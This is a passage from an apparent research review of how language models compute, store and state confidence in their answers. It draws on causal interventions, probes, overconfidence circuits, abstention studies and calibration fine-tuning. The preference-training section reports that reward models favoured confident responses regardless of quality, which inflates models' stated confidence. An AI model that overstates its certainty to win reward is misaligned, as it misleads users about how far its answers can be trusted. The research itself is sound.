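The cosine similarities between the directions for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence were 0.51, 0.60 and 0.65, far above the values for random directions but clearly below 1. A single direction could account for nearly three quarters of the three vectors' combined squared length. Each category had only twelve pairs, so noise probably lowered the similarities, and the true overlap may be greater. The shared part could represent uncertainty, or something else that all the altered prompts have in common, such as a problem that can't be solved as stated.

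The evidence so far therefore favours one shared direction with smaller components for particular kinds of doubt. Ji and colleagues' results are compatible with this. All their questions were short factual ones, and a model that doubts its answer to such a question usually does so because it doesn't know the fact. Vectors from three such datasets would look alike whether or not the model represents ambiguity or conflicting evidence differently from missing knowledge. Researchers could test this by computing the vector from ambiguous questions and from questions with contradictory sources, or by ablating the shared part and checking which kinds of hedge remain.

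## How a model computes the confidence it states

Steering along a direction can change a model's stated confidence, but this doesn't show where the number comes from when the model isn't steered. The model might compute its confidence only when it has to state it, or it might evaluate the answer earlier and retrieve the result when asked. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to determine which happens by tracing information through a model, one token position at a time.

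### Computed on request or stored with the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, on trivia questions. After Gemma answered each question, the researchers gave it the question and answer in a new prompt and asked it to rate its confidence in the answer using one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). Gemma got 77.4% of the questions right, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

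The two positions that matter most in the rating prompt are the newline immediately after the answer and the final colon, after the word "Confidence", where the network produces its rating. More than a hundred tokens of instructions lie between them.

Information in a transformer flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the activations at the newline cannot depend on the request for a rating, which comes later. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the newline may hold information about the answer, but the network doesn't compute a confidence until the colon. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, the network has already evaluated the answer by the newline and retrieves the stored result at the colon. If so, changing the activations at the newline should change the rating, and should do so in earlier layers than changing those at the colon.

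Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models compute confidence automatically while generating an answer. Their experiments support a slightly weaker claim, because the newline they studied is in the rating prompt. That prompt begins with a statement that the model will see a question and an answer it gave before, which is a clue that something about the answer will follow. The activations would be identical to those from the original answer only if the preceding text were identical, but the original prompt started with the confidence instructions.

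### Changing the activations at each position

Kumaran and colleagues built a steering vector by averaging the activations for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and subtracting the average for 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were right, so the vector reflects a difference in confidence, not correctness. They then added the vector or its opposite at one position in one layer, scaled to 6% or 15% of the usual length of an activation.

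For the patching test, they first replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens (the vectors that enter the first layer) with averages from other questions. Gemma could no longer tell what the answer was, and its confidence fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activation at a single position and layer and measured how much of the lost confidence came back:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

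Restoring the newline's activation at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the confidence lost through corruption. For example, if corruption had lowered the confidence from 85% to 5%, this would bring it back up to about 24%.

The noising test reversed this. The researchers left the answer unchanged and replaced the activation at one position with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence examples. In the last test, they swapped newline activations between questions that Gemma had rated with high confidence and questions it had rated with low confidence. As a control, they also swapped activations between questions with similar confidence.

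| Test | Newline after the answer | Final colon | Token after the newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Largest effect in layers 21–25 | Largest effect in layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Patching | 24.3% recovery at layer 25 | Nearly full recovery after layer 30 | −1.4% recovery at layer 25 |
| Noising | Partial disruption, peaking at layer 25 | Partial disruption after layer 30 | No effect |
| Swapping | Confidence moves towards the other question's, most at layer 26 | Same pattern in later layers | No effect |

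The nearly full recovery at the colon is unsurprising, because the network computes the rating directly from the colon's last-layer activation. The effect at the newline is more informative because it appears in all four tests, peaks several layers earlier than the effect at the colon, and is absent one token later.

The stronger steering pushed activations slightly outside their natural range, although Kumaran and colleagues write that their interventions stayed within it. At layer 25, the steered newline activations had a cosine similarity of 0.992 to 0.994 with the originals, while the activations for two different questions usually had a similarity of at least 0.998. But equally large changes one token later had no effect, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the effect of the steering.

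The swaps show that the newline holds something that determines part of the rating, but they don't establish that it is confidence. Kumaran and colleagues take them as proof that it is, rather than content that correlates with confidence. However, swapping the newline would move the rating in the same way if the newline stored only that the question was about an obscure person, and later positions turned obscurity into low confidence. The test can't distinguish a finished estimate of confidence from the information used to compute one, or the model's knowledge about itself from how difficult the question is in general.

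### Blocking attention between positions

To find out which routes the information takes, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions, so that information could not pass directly from one to the other. They counted how often this changed the first token of the rating.

Blocking the colon from reading the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking it from reading the token after the newline, so the model doesn't seem to evaluate the answer by going back to it at the colon. Surprisingly, blocking the colon from reading the newline changed no more ratings than that either. Kumaran and colleagues suspected that the information was reaching the colon through the long instructions instead, so they wrote a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. With this prompt, blocking the colon from reading the newline changed about 21% of ratings,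 with the peak in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the newline from reading the answer changed about 20%, with the peak in layers 22 to 28. The order of the layers suggests that information goes from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

An appendix gives further results for the long prompt, which help to show how much of the information takes this route.

| Blocked connections | Ratings changed |
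|---|---|
| All later tokens reading the newline | 20% |
| All later tokens reading the last token of the answer | 50% |
| The same, except that the newline can still read it | 20% |
| All later tokens reading any token of the answer | 70% |
| The same, except that the newline can still read them | 40% |

Letting only the newline read the answer reduces the change from 70 percentage points to 40, so the newline passes on useful information. But much of the information about the answer must reach the rating by other routes, because 40 points of change remain and four in five ratings keep their first token when no later token can read the newline.

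One of those routes may be a form of on-demand computation. The instruction tokens come after the answer, and many of them come after the request to rate it. The model could evaluate the answer at those tokens and pass the result to the colon. Kumaran and colleagues ruled out that the model does this evaluation at the colon itself, but not that it does some of it at the instruction tokens. They call cached retrieval the dominant pathway, though not the only one. The blocking results show that this pathway exists but don't clearly show that it is dominant.

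### A separate evaluation of the answer

Even if the network stores its confidence at the newline, that confidence could just be a summary of token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on human decisions. In a first-order account, confidence comes from the same signal that produced the decision, which for a language model would be the probability of the answer's tokens. In a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the decision, which makes it possible to notice a mistake after committing to it. Braun and colleagues use the same theory when they combine their doubt directions with token entropy. They treat token entropy as a first-order signal that a model may be unable to put into words.

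Kumaran and colleagues summarised the log probabilities of each answer's tokens with six statistics: the mean, minimum, maximum, variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. A linear regression on all six explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The newline's activation at layer 40 explained a further 38% when added to the regression.

The 38% may be too low. In another analysis in the same paper, newline activations alone explained about 75% of the variance. The two regressions limited overfitting differently, which matters a great deal when each activation has thousands of coordinates and there are only 3,000 questions. Probes also read confidence best at layer 40, well after layers 21 to 26, where interventions at the newline had their largest effects.

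The researchers also tested the last token before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first token. If stated confidence came directly from the signals that produced the answer, changing the activations at this position should affect it. Steering, patching and noising these activations had no effect, and they explained only about 20% of the variance in stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues infer that stated confidence mostly comes from an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, made after the model generates the answer.

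This is good evidence against a simple readout of token probabilities. However, the six measures cover only the tokens of the answer Gemma gave, not how it spread its probability over other answers. A linear regression can also miss a curved relationship. A first-order account with a better measure of the model's uncertainty would explain more than 10%.

The extra variance also may not reflect correctness. If Gemma gave higher ratings to all its answers about sport, whether or not it was better at sport, a probe could learn this from the newline and explain more of the variance in stated confidence. The mean log probability of the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence, so the separate evaluation doesn't make Gemma's stated confidence better than its token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

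### Results in other models

The main pattern also appeared when Gemma stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 and when it answered maths problems. On multiple-choice exam questions, where most ratings were high, swapping produced only a non-significant trend.

In the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, the newline again affected stated confidence in earlier layers than the colon did. Patching, noising and swapping had effects comparable to those in Gemma, but steering had a weaker effect. Qwen seldom used the extreme confidence classes, so Kumaran and colleagues had to build its steering vectors from answers rated "Likely" and "Unlikely". The smaller contrast between these classes may explain the weaker effect.

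Magistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters and 40 layers, writes out its reasoning before answering. Patching the newline restored a substantial part of its confidence. Swaps also moved its confidence, mainly from low to high, which is understandable because Magistral rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain". But noising the newline had no effect. Using probes, the researchers found that information about the coming rating increased during the reasoning and was about as strong at the last reasoning token as at the newline. The newline can therefore supply the confidence signal, but Magistral doesn't need it, because the network could use other copies when the researchers removed the one at the newline.

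All three models had training beyond pretraining, and the researchers didn't train any of them to state confidence. The experiments therefore can't determine whether pretraining alone produces the stored evaluation, or whether confidence training would strengthen it. Kumaran and colleagues also used only one wording for each type of prompt. They suggest testing whether an instruction to sound uncertain changes the evaluation at the newline or only how the model converts it into a rating at the colon.

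### Shared circuits for answers and uncertainty

Even if a model evaluates its answer after finding it, the evaluation may depend on the same parts of the network. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this for internal uncertainty in eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, three of them base models. For each model, they trained a linear probe on the last layer's activation at the end of the question to estimate P(IK), the chance that the model would answer correctly. They then damaged parts of the network and checked whether the model's accuracy and the probe's estimate changed together.

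In one test, researchers erased the subject of a question, such as "Google Street View", by setting its embeddings to zero. They then restored the original activations at one location at a time. If restoring a location brought back half of the lost probability of the right answer, it should also bring back half of the probe's lost confidence. This prediction explained more than 60% of the variance in most cases. In another test, they switched off whole attention or feed-forward layers, one at a time. The change in the probe's estimate predicted the change in accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but the median R² was only 0.33.

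Teplica and colleagues conclude that a model's uncertainty arises largely in the parts of the network that also produce its answers. They suggest that the model draws on its own attempt to answer rather than running a separate calculation. This result is less surprising given that losing the subject of the question would prevent the network from finding the answer and would also disable any predictor that uses the subject, such as a probe for whether it is familiar or obscure.

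The first test also excluded questions where the model gave the right answer a probability of 5% or less, because there was almost no accuracy to lose. These questions would best separate confidence from correctness, since the model can be confidently wrong on them. In one such case, the model was wrong about which instrument Terence Blanchard plays, but the probe still indicated high confidence. Teplica and colleagues suggest that the probe may follow the path that leads to the wrong answer in these cases.

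The probe's estimate and the model's stated confidence are different quantities, and they could have different origins. The nearly perpendicular accuracy and confidence directions in Miao and Ungar's study might suggest this. A study of overconfidence compares the two more directly.

### A circuit that raises stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that make it state high confidence in wrong answers. The instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answered questions from PopQA, MMLU and NQ-Open, then rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99.

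They needed a measure that changes smoothly when activations change slightly, which a written number doesn't. They used logits, the scores that a network computes for each possible next token before turning them into probabilities, and defined the target-set logit difference:

TSLD = mean logit of {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99} − mean logit of {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}

They took the logit of each number's first token. A high TSLD means that the network favours high ratings over low ones.

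Zhao and colleagues then replaced each wrong answer in the prompt with the true one and kept everything else the same. The change in TSLD correlated with the change in stated confidence at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama, so TSLD is a reasonable stand-in for stated confidence. The swap lowered confidence for some questions, raised it for others and left the rest about the same. They searched for the circuit using only the questions on which confidence fell sharply.

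A network has too many internal connections to test each one separately, so they estimated the importance of each from gradients:

importance of a → b ≈ (change in a's output caused by the swap) × (average effect of b's input on TSLD)

This gave high scores to a small share of the connections. Keeping only the top 3,000, less than 0.6% of the total, preserved most of the effect. Removing those 3,000 reduced TSLD by 74% to 79%.

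The ten most important components were mostly in the middle and late layers. In Qwen, nearly all were feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that transform the vector at each position separately, and eight of the top ten on PopQA were also in the top ten on both other datasets. In Llama, two attention heads in layers 13 and 14 were also important. Several early blocks in Llama had high scores but no effect when Zhao and colleagues ablated them individually, so the components that mattered there were also in the middle and late layers.

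Zhao and colleagues call this circuit compact, which is fair for its connections but less so for its components. On PopQA, nine of Qwen's ten components were entire feed-forward blocks, a quarter of the model's total, although the researchers changed them only at the last position. The components' effects also overlapped. On PopQA, ablating Qwen's ten components one at a time gave reductions in TSLD that added up to 20.3, but ablating all ten together reduced it by only 8.5.

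They also traced the circuit that retrieves the fact, using the same Qwen model and questions. Only three components were in the top ten for both circuits. This contrasts with Teplica and colleagues' finding and suggests that stated confidence may be poor because the information that predicts correctness arises in the circuits that find the answer, while largely different components set the number the model writes.

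### Confidence in a substituted answer

A further test suggests that the swap may not isolate the effect of correctness. Qwen wrongly answered that Henry Feilden was an architect. Zhao and colleagues tried replacing "architect" with the true answer, "politician", and with "political leader", "priest" and "board game". They did the same for other questions.

| Replacement for the wrong answer | Average change in TSLD | Top-ten components in common |
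|---|---|---|
| True answer | −8.50 | 10 |
| True answer in other words | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | −8.68 | 7 |

Replacing the model's answer with any other answer lowered confidence by about the same amount. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit responds to whether the answer is the one the model committed to, and that whether the answer is correct has little effect.

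The choice of questions weakens this conclusion. The experiment used only questions that the model got wrong and on which its confidence fell when the correct answer was inserted. A model that assessed whether each answer was correct would behave the same way on these questions. If it assigned a high probability to Feilden being an architect, it should have low confidence in "politician", "priest" and "board game" alike.

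Zhao and colleagues ran the same search on the questions where the true answer raised confidence, which would be more informative about correctness. They found a different circuit with more attention heads, which shared none of its top ten components with the first. The network may therefore have components that respond to a true answer when it detects one. The evidence for an insensitive circuit applies to confident mistakes and may not apply to stated confidence in general.

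### Better calibration or just lower confidence

Zhao and colleagues next changed the ten components while the models rated all their answers, right and wrong. In one version, they replaced each component's output with its average over the prompts that contained the true answer. In the other, they subtracted from each output a multiple of the average difference between that component's outputs for the wrong answer and the true one. The best setting reduced ECE on PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.018 in Llama. In a larger, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, subtraction reduced it from 0.647 to 0.068.

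These models were extremely overconfident, so almost anything that lowered their confidence would have reduced ECE. For a rough comparison, the last column of the table estimates the Brier score after lowering every stated confidence by the same amount. If average confidence exceeds accuracy by g, subtracting g from every stated confidence lowers the Brier score by g². The estimate assumes that g equals ECE, which is true if the model is overconfident at every level of confidence. If the model is underconfident at some levels, g is smaller than ECE and the Brier score would be higher than the estimate.

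| Model and dataset | Original ECE | Original Brier | Best Brier after changing the circuit | Estimated Brier after a uniform reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.130 | 0.188 |
| Qwen, NQ-Open | 0.551 | 0.485 | 0.159 | 0.181 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.263 | 0.231 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.495 | 0.146 | 0.170 |
| Llama, NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.453 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
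| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.265 | 0.242 | 0.236 |

Lowering every confidence by the same amount would produce most of the improvement on PopQA and NQ-Open. It could do better than changing the circuit on MMLU in both models, and slightly better on Llama's NQ-Open answers. Changing the circuit has a clear advantage on PopQA and on Qwen's NQ-Open answers, but that advantage could come from moving the confidences closer together, which can improve the Brier score without separating right from wrong answers any better.

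For Llama on PopQA, Zhao and colleagues got the lowest ECE, 0.018, by replacing the components' outputs with averages, which gave a Brier score of 0.161. Subtraction at medium strength had a higher ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146. Since the Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination, replacement with averages probably separated right answers from wrong ones less well than subtraction did. AUROC would settle this, but Zhao and colleagues don't report it.

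Zhao and colleagues compared their method with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts each stated confidence into a new one. A rising curve keeps the ranking of the answers, so it can't change AUROC. Platt scaling had a lower ECE than the best change to the circuit in all four comparisons. On Llama's NQ-Open answers, its ECE was 0.036, compared with 0.088 for the best circuit change. Zhao and colleagues say that they mainly want causal evidence about the circuit and aren't trying to beat such methods. Their results are convincing evidence that these components strongly affect how high the model's confidence is, but provide much less evidence that the components control how well confidence follows correctness.

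### Confidence and the decision to abstain

If a model has an internal confidence signal, it might use that signal both to report its confidence and to decide whether to answer or abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied the second use in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each. They measured confidence both as the token probability of the chosen option, rescaled to improve calibration, and as the confidence the model stated in a separate prompt. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining.

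GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% of all questions when it had to answer every one. When its original token-based confidence was 10 percentage points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to abstain. Question difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text and the question's topic predicted abstention much less well. But even token-based confidence predicted it only loosely, with a pseudo-R² (a rough counterpart of R² for yes-or-no outcomes) of 0.106 in a regression.

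In another test, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. All four models abstained more at higher thresholds and when their original confidence was lower. GPT-4o abstained far too often. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The threshold had little effect on Gemma 3 27B until the researchers tried 20 new wordings and picked the one that worked best.

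The causal evidence comes from steering Gemma by adding a confidence vector to its activations, one layer at a time, at up to 6% of the activation's length. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Averaged over steering in layers 30 to 40, it abstained on 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Between these two extremes, the number of questions it answered almost tripled, but its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

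The vector probably doesn't represent only confidence. Kumaran and colleagues built it from questions on which Gemma could abstain. They ranked the questions by margin, the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, and subtracted the average activation on low-margin questions from the average on high-margin questions. The vector may therefore partly represent a preference for abstaining, in which case steering with it would change how often Gemma abstains even if confidence had no influence on abstention.

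Their mediation analysis, which divides the effect of steering into separate pathways, has the same problem. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26.2% to changes in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision. But they measured the change in confidence as the change in that same margin. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained whenever the margin was negative. A change in the margin would therefore almost inevitably account for much of the change in abstention. Steering with a vector built from questions without an abstain option would be a cleaner test.

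The results for stated confidence avoid this circularity, because the models stated it before they had the option to abstain. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token-based confidence and question difficulty. Stated and token-based confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a model's stated confidence reflects something that also affects its behaviour and isn't fully captured by token probabilities.

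In Gemma, probes on activations at the last token before the answer explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in token-based confidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, the corresponding position held much less information about stated confidence, and changing it had no effect. The question format may explain the difference. By that point in a multiple-choice question, the network has read every option and can evaluate them before it picks one, but in an open question it has no answer to evaluate yet.

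The same activations contained little information about whether Gemma's answer was right. A probe for correctness had an AUROC of only 0.59, and it didn't help predict abstention beyond what the two measures of confidence already predicted. In this test, whether Gemma abstained depended on its confidence, even though that confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy.

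## What fine-tuning changes inside the model: refusal and uncertainty

Training a model to state its confidence can improve its numbers in several ways, and only some of them involve a signal that the model already had. To compare them, suppose that a model computes its stated confidence as

stated confidence = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is an activation, w is a vector of weights that reads it (the readout), b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. Real networks are more complicated, but the formula has room for four kinds of change:

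- Training enlarges the signal, so that right and wrong answers lie further apart in h along the correctness direction.
- Training turns the readout w towards a correctness direction that stays as it was.
- Training adds a new feature to h that predicts correctness.
- Training shifts b, which raises or lowers every confidence together.

Fine-tuning can amplify an uncertainty signal the model already has, either by making the signal larger or by changing the readout so that it responds more to the signal. The main rival explanation is that fine-tuning creates a new feature. Fine-tuning could also shift the model's expressed uncertainty by the same amount on every question, which requires no information about whether its answers are correct.

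### The four changes in numbers

Suppose h has two coordinates. The first is 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and the second is unrelated to correctness. Before training, w is (0.5, 1) and b is 2.

| Answer | h | Before training | After b falls from 2 to 0 | After any of the other three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (1, 1) | 97% | 82% | 99% |
| Right | (1, −1) | 82% | 38% | 92% |
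| Wrong | (−1, 1) | 92% | 62% | 82% |
| Wrong | (−1, −1) | 62% | 18% | 38% |
| Mean | | 83% | 50% | 78% |
| AUROC | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The shift lowers average confidence to 50%, which matches the accuracy, but doesn't change the ranking of the answers. The last column can result from tripling the first coordinate, changing w to (1.5, 1), or adding a third coordinate with the same values as the first and a weight of 1. All three give exactly the same confidences, so nobody could tell from the model's output which change was made.

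Measurements along the original correctness direction, here the first coordinate, do separate them:

| Change | Gap between right and wrong answers along the direction | Change in w·h from one unit of steering | AUROC after ablating the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger signal | 6 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Turned readout | 2 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| New feature | 2 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Shift | 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Only the new feature lets the trained model keep most of its ability to rank answers once the old direction is gone.

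A shift can appear to improve the ranking if the model prints whole percentages. If w·h + b is 6 for one answer and 8 for another, both print as 100%. Lowering b by 6 changes them to 50% and 88%, revealing the order that rounding hid. Many untrained models give nearly all their answers the maximum confidence, so a rise in AUROC doesn't quite rule out a shift as the cause unless the researchers compute confidence from the token probabilities of the numbers.

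### Refusals and unfamiliar names

Researchers have traced the internal effects of fine-tuning best for refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that one direction in a chat model's activations mediates whether it refuses harmful requests. Later work found more structure than a single direction captures. Stated confidence is more closely paralleled when a model declines to answer a harmless question because it doesn't know the answer.

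In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined whether chat models base such refusals on features that exist before chat training. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They searched sparse autoencoders trained on the base model for features that were active at the last token of an entity's name. For each entity type, they scored each feature by how much more often it was active on known entities than on unknown ones, or the reverse. They chose the features whose lowest score across the four types was highest.

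The middle layers contained one feature for known entities and one for unknown entities. The unknown-entity feature was active on an invented basketball player called Wilson Brown, the film title "20 Angry Men", and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. When they added the base model's unknown-entity direction to the activations, the chat model refused almost every time. Adding the known-entity direction made refusals slightly less common, and in one example the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown.

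The steering results alone would be weak evidence, because the added vectors were about twice as long as the activations. The ablation result is more convincing. Without the unknown-entity direction, the chat model refused far less often, so its refusals normally depend on a direction that the base model already had. Google's report on Gemma 2 mentions training examples that encourage refusals to reduce hallucinations. Those examples probably taught the chat model to connect the existing feature to a refusal, which is a turned readout in the formula. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

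The connection may be indirect, because the two features also affect how the model recalls facts. Some attention heads carry facts about an entity from its name to the position where the model answers. Adding the unknown-entity direction made these heads attend less to the name, even when the entity was known, and adding the known-entity direction made them attend more. Steering might therefore cause a refusal by preventing recall. In that case, chat training could have linked refusals to failed recall rather than to the entity feature itself, and the base model's direction would still control refusals through its effect on recall.

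*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that favour declining to answer are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar entities suppress them. In the formula's terms, the default is a constant that favours refusal, and familiarity is a signal that can outweigh it. This also suggests how some hallucinations arise. If the model recognises a person's name but has learned little else about them, familiarity can switch off the default even though the model lacks the answer.

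### Limits of the comparison with refusal

Refusing requires only a threshold, but stating 70% confidence requires a scale that matches the model's accuracy. A feature that is either on or off can therefore control refusals well but support only two levels of confidence.

Like any probe that reads only the question, entity recognition can't help a model assign higher confidence to a right answer than to a wrong answer to the same question, and it may partly measure how hard the question is for any model.

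Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the same features affect what a model says about its own knowledge. They asked the model "Are you sure you know" a given entity, and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next token. Without steering, the model favoured "Yes" even for unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction to prompts about known entities moved the scores towards "No". Adding the known-entity direction to prompts about unknown entities moved them slightly towards "Yes". So a feature that strongly affects refusals can have only a modest effect on the model's answer when it is asked directly about the same knowledge.

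*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares three ways of eliciting uncertainty. In situations that called for uncertainty, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it gave a number. The number was usually 5, the top of the scale. A single internal signal with a different constant b for each format could produce these rates, so they don't show that each format uses a different signal. Either way, a model that abstains sensibly may still give useless numbers.

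Ferrando and colleagues found a second feature that is a better candidate for graded confidence. They looked for features whose strength just before the answer differed between questions the chat version of Gemma 2B answered correctly and those it answered incorrectly. The best one predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation", so it seems to represent missing information in general. This evidence is correlational, and it comes from a model that had already had chat training, so it doesn't show what that training changed.

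### Evidence that fine-tuning reuses mechanisms

An earlier example of reuse involves entity tracking, the ability to follow, for example, which object is in which box. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024) compared Llama-7B with fine-tuned versions that were better at this task, and found that they all used the same circuit. Copying activations from a fine-tuned model into the original improved the original's performance, mostly by giving it better information about positions in the text. This looks more like strengthening an existing signal than adding a new feature. The same test could be applied to confidence training. If copying activations from the trained model improved the untrained model's stated confidence, the improvement would have to lie in h; otherwise, it would probably lie in the readout.

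Fine-tuning can also do something much simpler. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models that learn a general behaviour from narrow training data. In many cases, the training amounted to adding nearly the same vector c to the activations for every input. The formula then becomes

w·(h + c) + b = w·h + (w·c + b)

which is just a shift. If confidence training worked this way, it could lower average confidence but would not help the model distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

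The effect of adding a constant vector c is harder to predict in a real network, because c passes through later layers that aren't linear. Wang and colleagues found that a constant vector was sometimes enough to produce even behaviour that appears only on certain inputs. So a researcher who finds that confidence training adds a constant vector would still have to check how that vector affects AUROC.

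These studies make it a reasonable first guess that confidence training reuses existing mechanisms, but they can't establish it. Base models need to track entities to predict ordinary text, but they don't need to state how likely their own answers are to be right. Pretraining therefore gives less reason to expect a complete mechanism for stating confidence that fine-tuning only has to connect.

### How preference training may inflate confidence

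Most chat models have had training that affects their stated confidence before anyone tries to calibrate it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. Miao and Ungar write that instruction tuning and RLHF push stated confidence further towards certainty, citing Tian and colleagues (2023) and Leng and colleagues. Leng and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward models, which favoured responses with high stated confidence regardless of quality. A language model trained on such rewards would learn to state high confidence in all its responses.

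The evidence on RLHF's overall effect is mixed. According to Cacioli, Tian and colleagues found that the stated confidence of RLHF models can be better calibrated than their token probabilities, although it is still too high with simple prompts. In Miao and Ungar's tests, the tuned versions of Llama and Qwen were much more confident than the base versions before any steering, but the tuned Mistral was not. These increases don't directly measure inflated confidence, since the tuned models may also have solved more of the problems.

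If preference training mainly raises b, the model's information about its correctness should survive, and ties at the maximum would hide part of the ranking without erasing it. Zhao and colleagues similarly propose that the circuit they found may impose a default bias towards high confidence. This would fit their results on trivia questions, where uniformly reducing confidence could have produced most of the improvement they got from changing the circuit. But preference training could also weaken the readout, and then lowering the average confidence afterwards would not restore the ranking.

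Fine-tuning may also raise a model's stated confidence by making its answers more uniform. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, found that fine-tuned models are generally less uncertain about which tokens to write, though how much less depends heavily on the task. They measured the variety of the text, not stated confidence. But if a model's stated confidence partly reflects how consistently it would answer, then training that makes its answers more uniform would raise its confidence without making it more accurate.

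### A failed experiment on Gemma 3 4B and its rescue

The activations of Gemma 3 4B contained much more information about whether its answers were correct than its stated confidence did. Cacioli trained the model to close that gap and preregistered the plan, including the conditions for abandoning it.

He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and converted the number of right answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He then fine-tuned the model to write its most frequent answer followed by the target. The plan included a filter that kept only the 1,107 questions where the most frequent answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers.

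The training failed because the filter removed nearly all the low targets, so the model could fit the rest by almost always stating 95%. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the plan required Cacioli to stop. He then ran an unplanned experiment using all 2,000 questions. As a control, he also trained a model on the same answers with the targets shuffled among the questions.

| Test on 1,000 new trivia questions | Before training | With the filter | Without the filter | Shuffled targets |
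|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 | 0.501 |
| Share of answers at maximum confidence | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% | not reported |
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% | not reported |

The shuffled control shows that practice with the format wasn't enough, and that the model needed targets that matched the questions. However, the model didn't learn a graded scale. It stated 5% for 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right, and 95% for 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right. The targets may explain this, because Gemma had given either zero or ten right answers to 85% of the training questions.

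Accuracy fell by about 7.5 points in both versions. Wrong answers in the training data are unlikely to be the cause, since the filtered version contained none. The fall also means that the trained model was rating a different set of answers from the original model, so some of the gain in AUROC could come from answers that were easier to rate.

The result is consistent with training that redirected the model's readout to information it already represented. A probe on the original model's middle layer had an AUROC of 0.837, higher than the trained model's 0.774, so the training didn't have to create new information about correctness. But Cacioli did not examine the activations after training, so a new feature could also explain the result. The targets also described questions rather than individual answers, so a detector of questions that Gemma usually gets wrong would fit them perfectly, as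 it would have fitted the averaged labels of Lin, Hilton and Evans.

Accuracy on exam questions also seemed to rise after training, from 54.2% to 77.4%, but this figure is hard to trust. Training changed the format of the answers, so Cacioli used a different program to extract them for each version of the model. He could extract only 66 of the 498 answers from the shuffled control. The experiment used one model and one training run, and he presents the positive result as exploratory.

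### Confidence that ignores the answer

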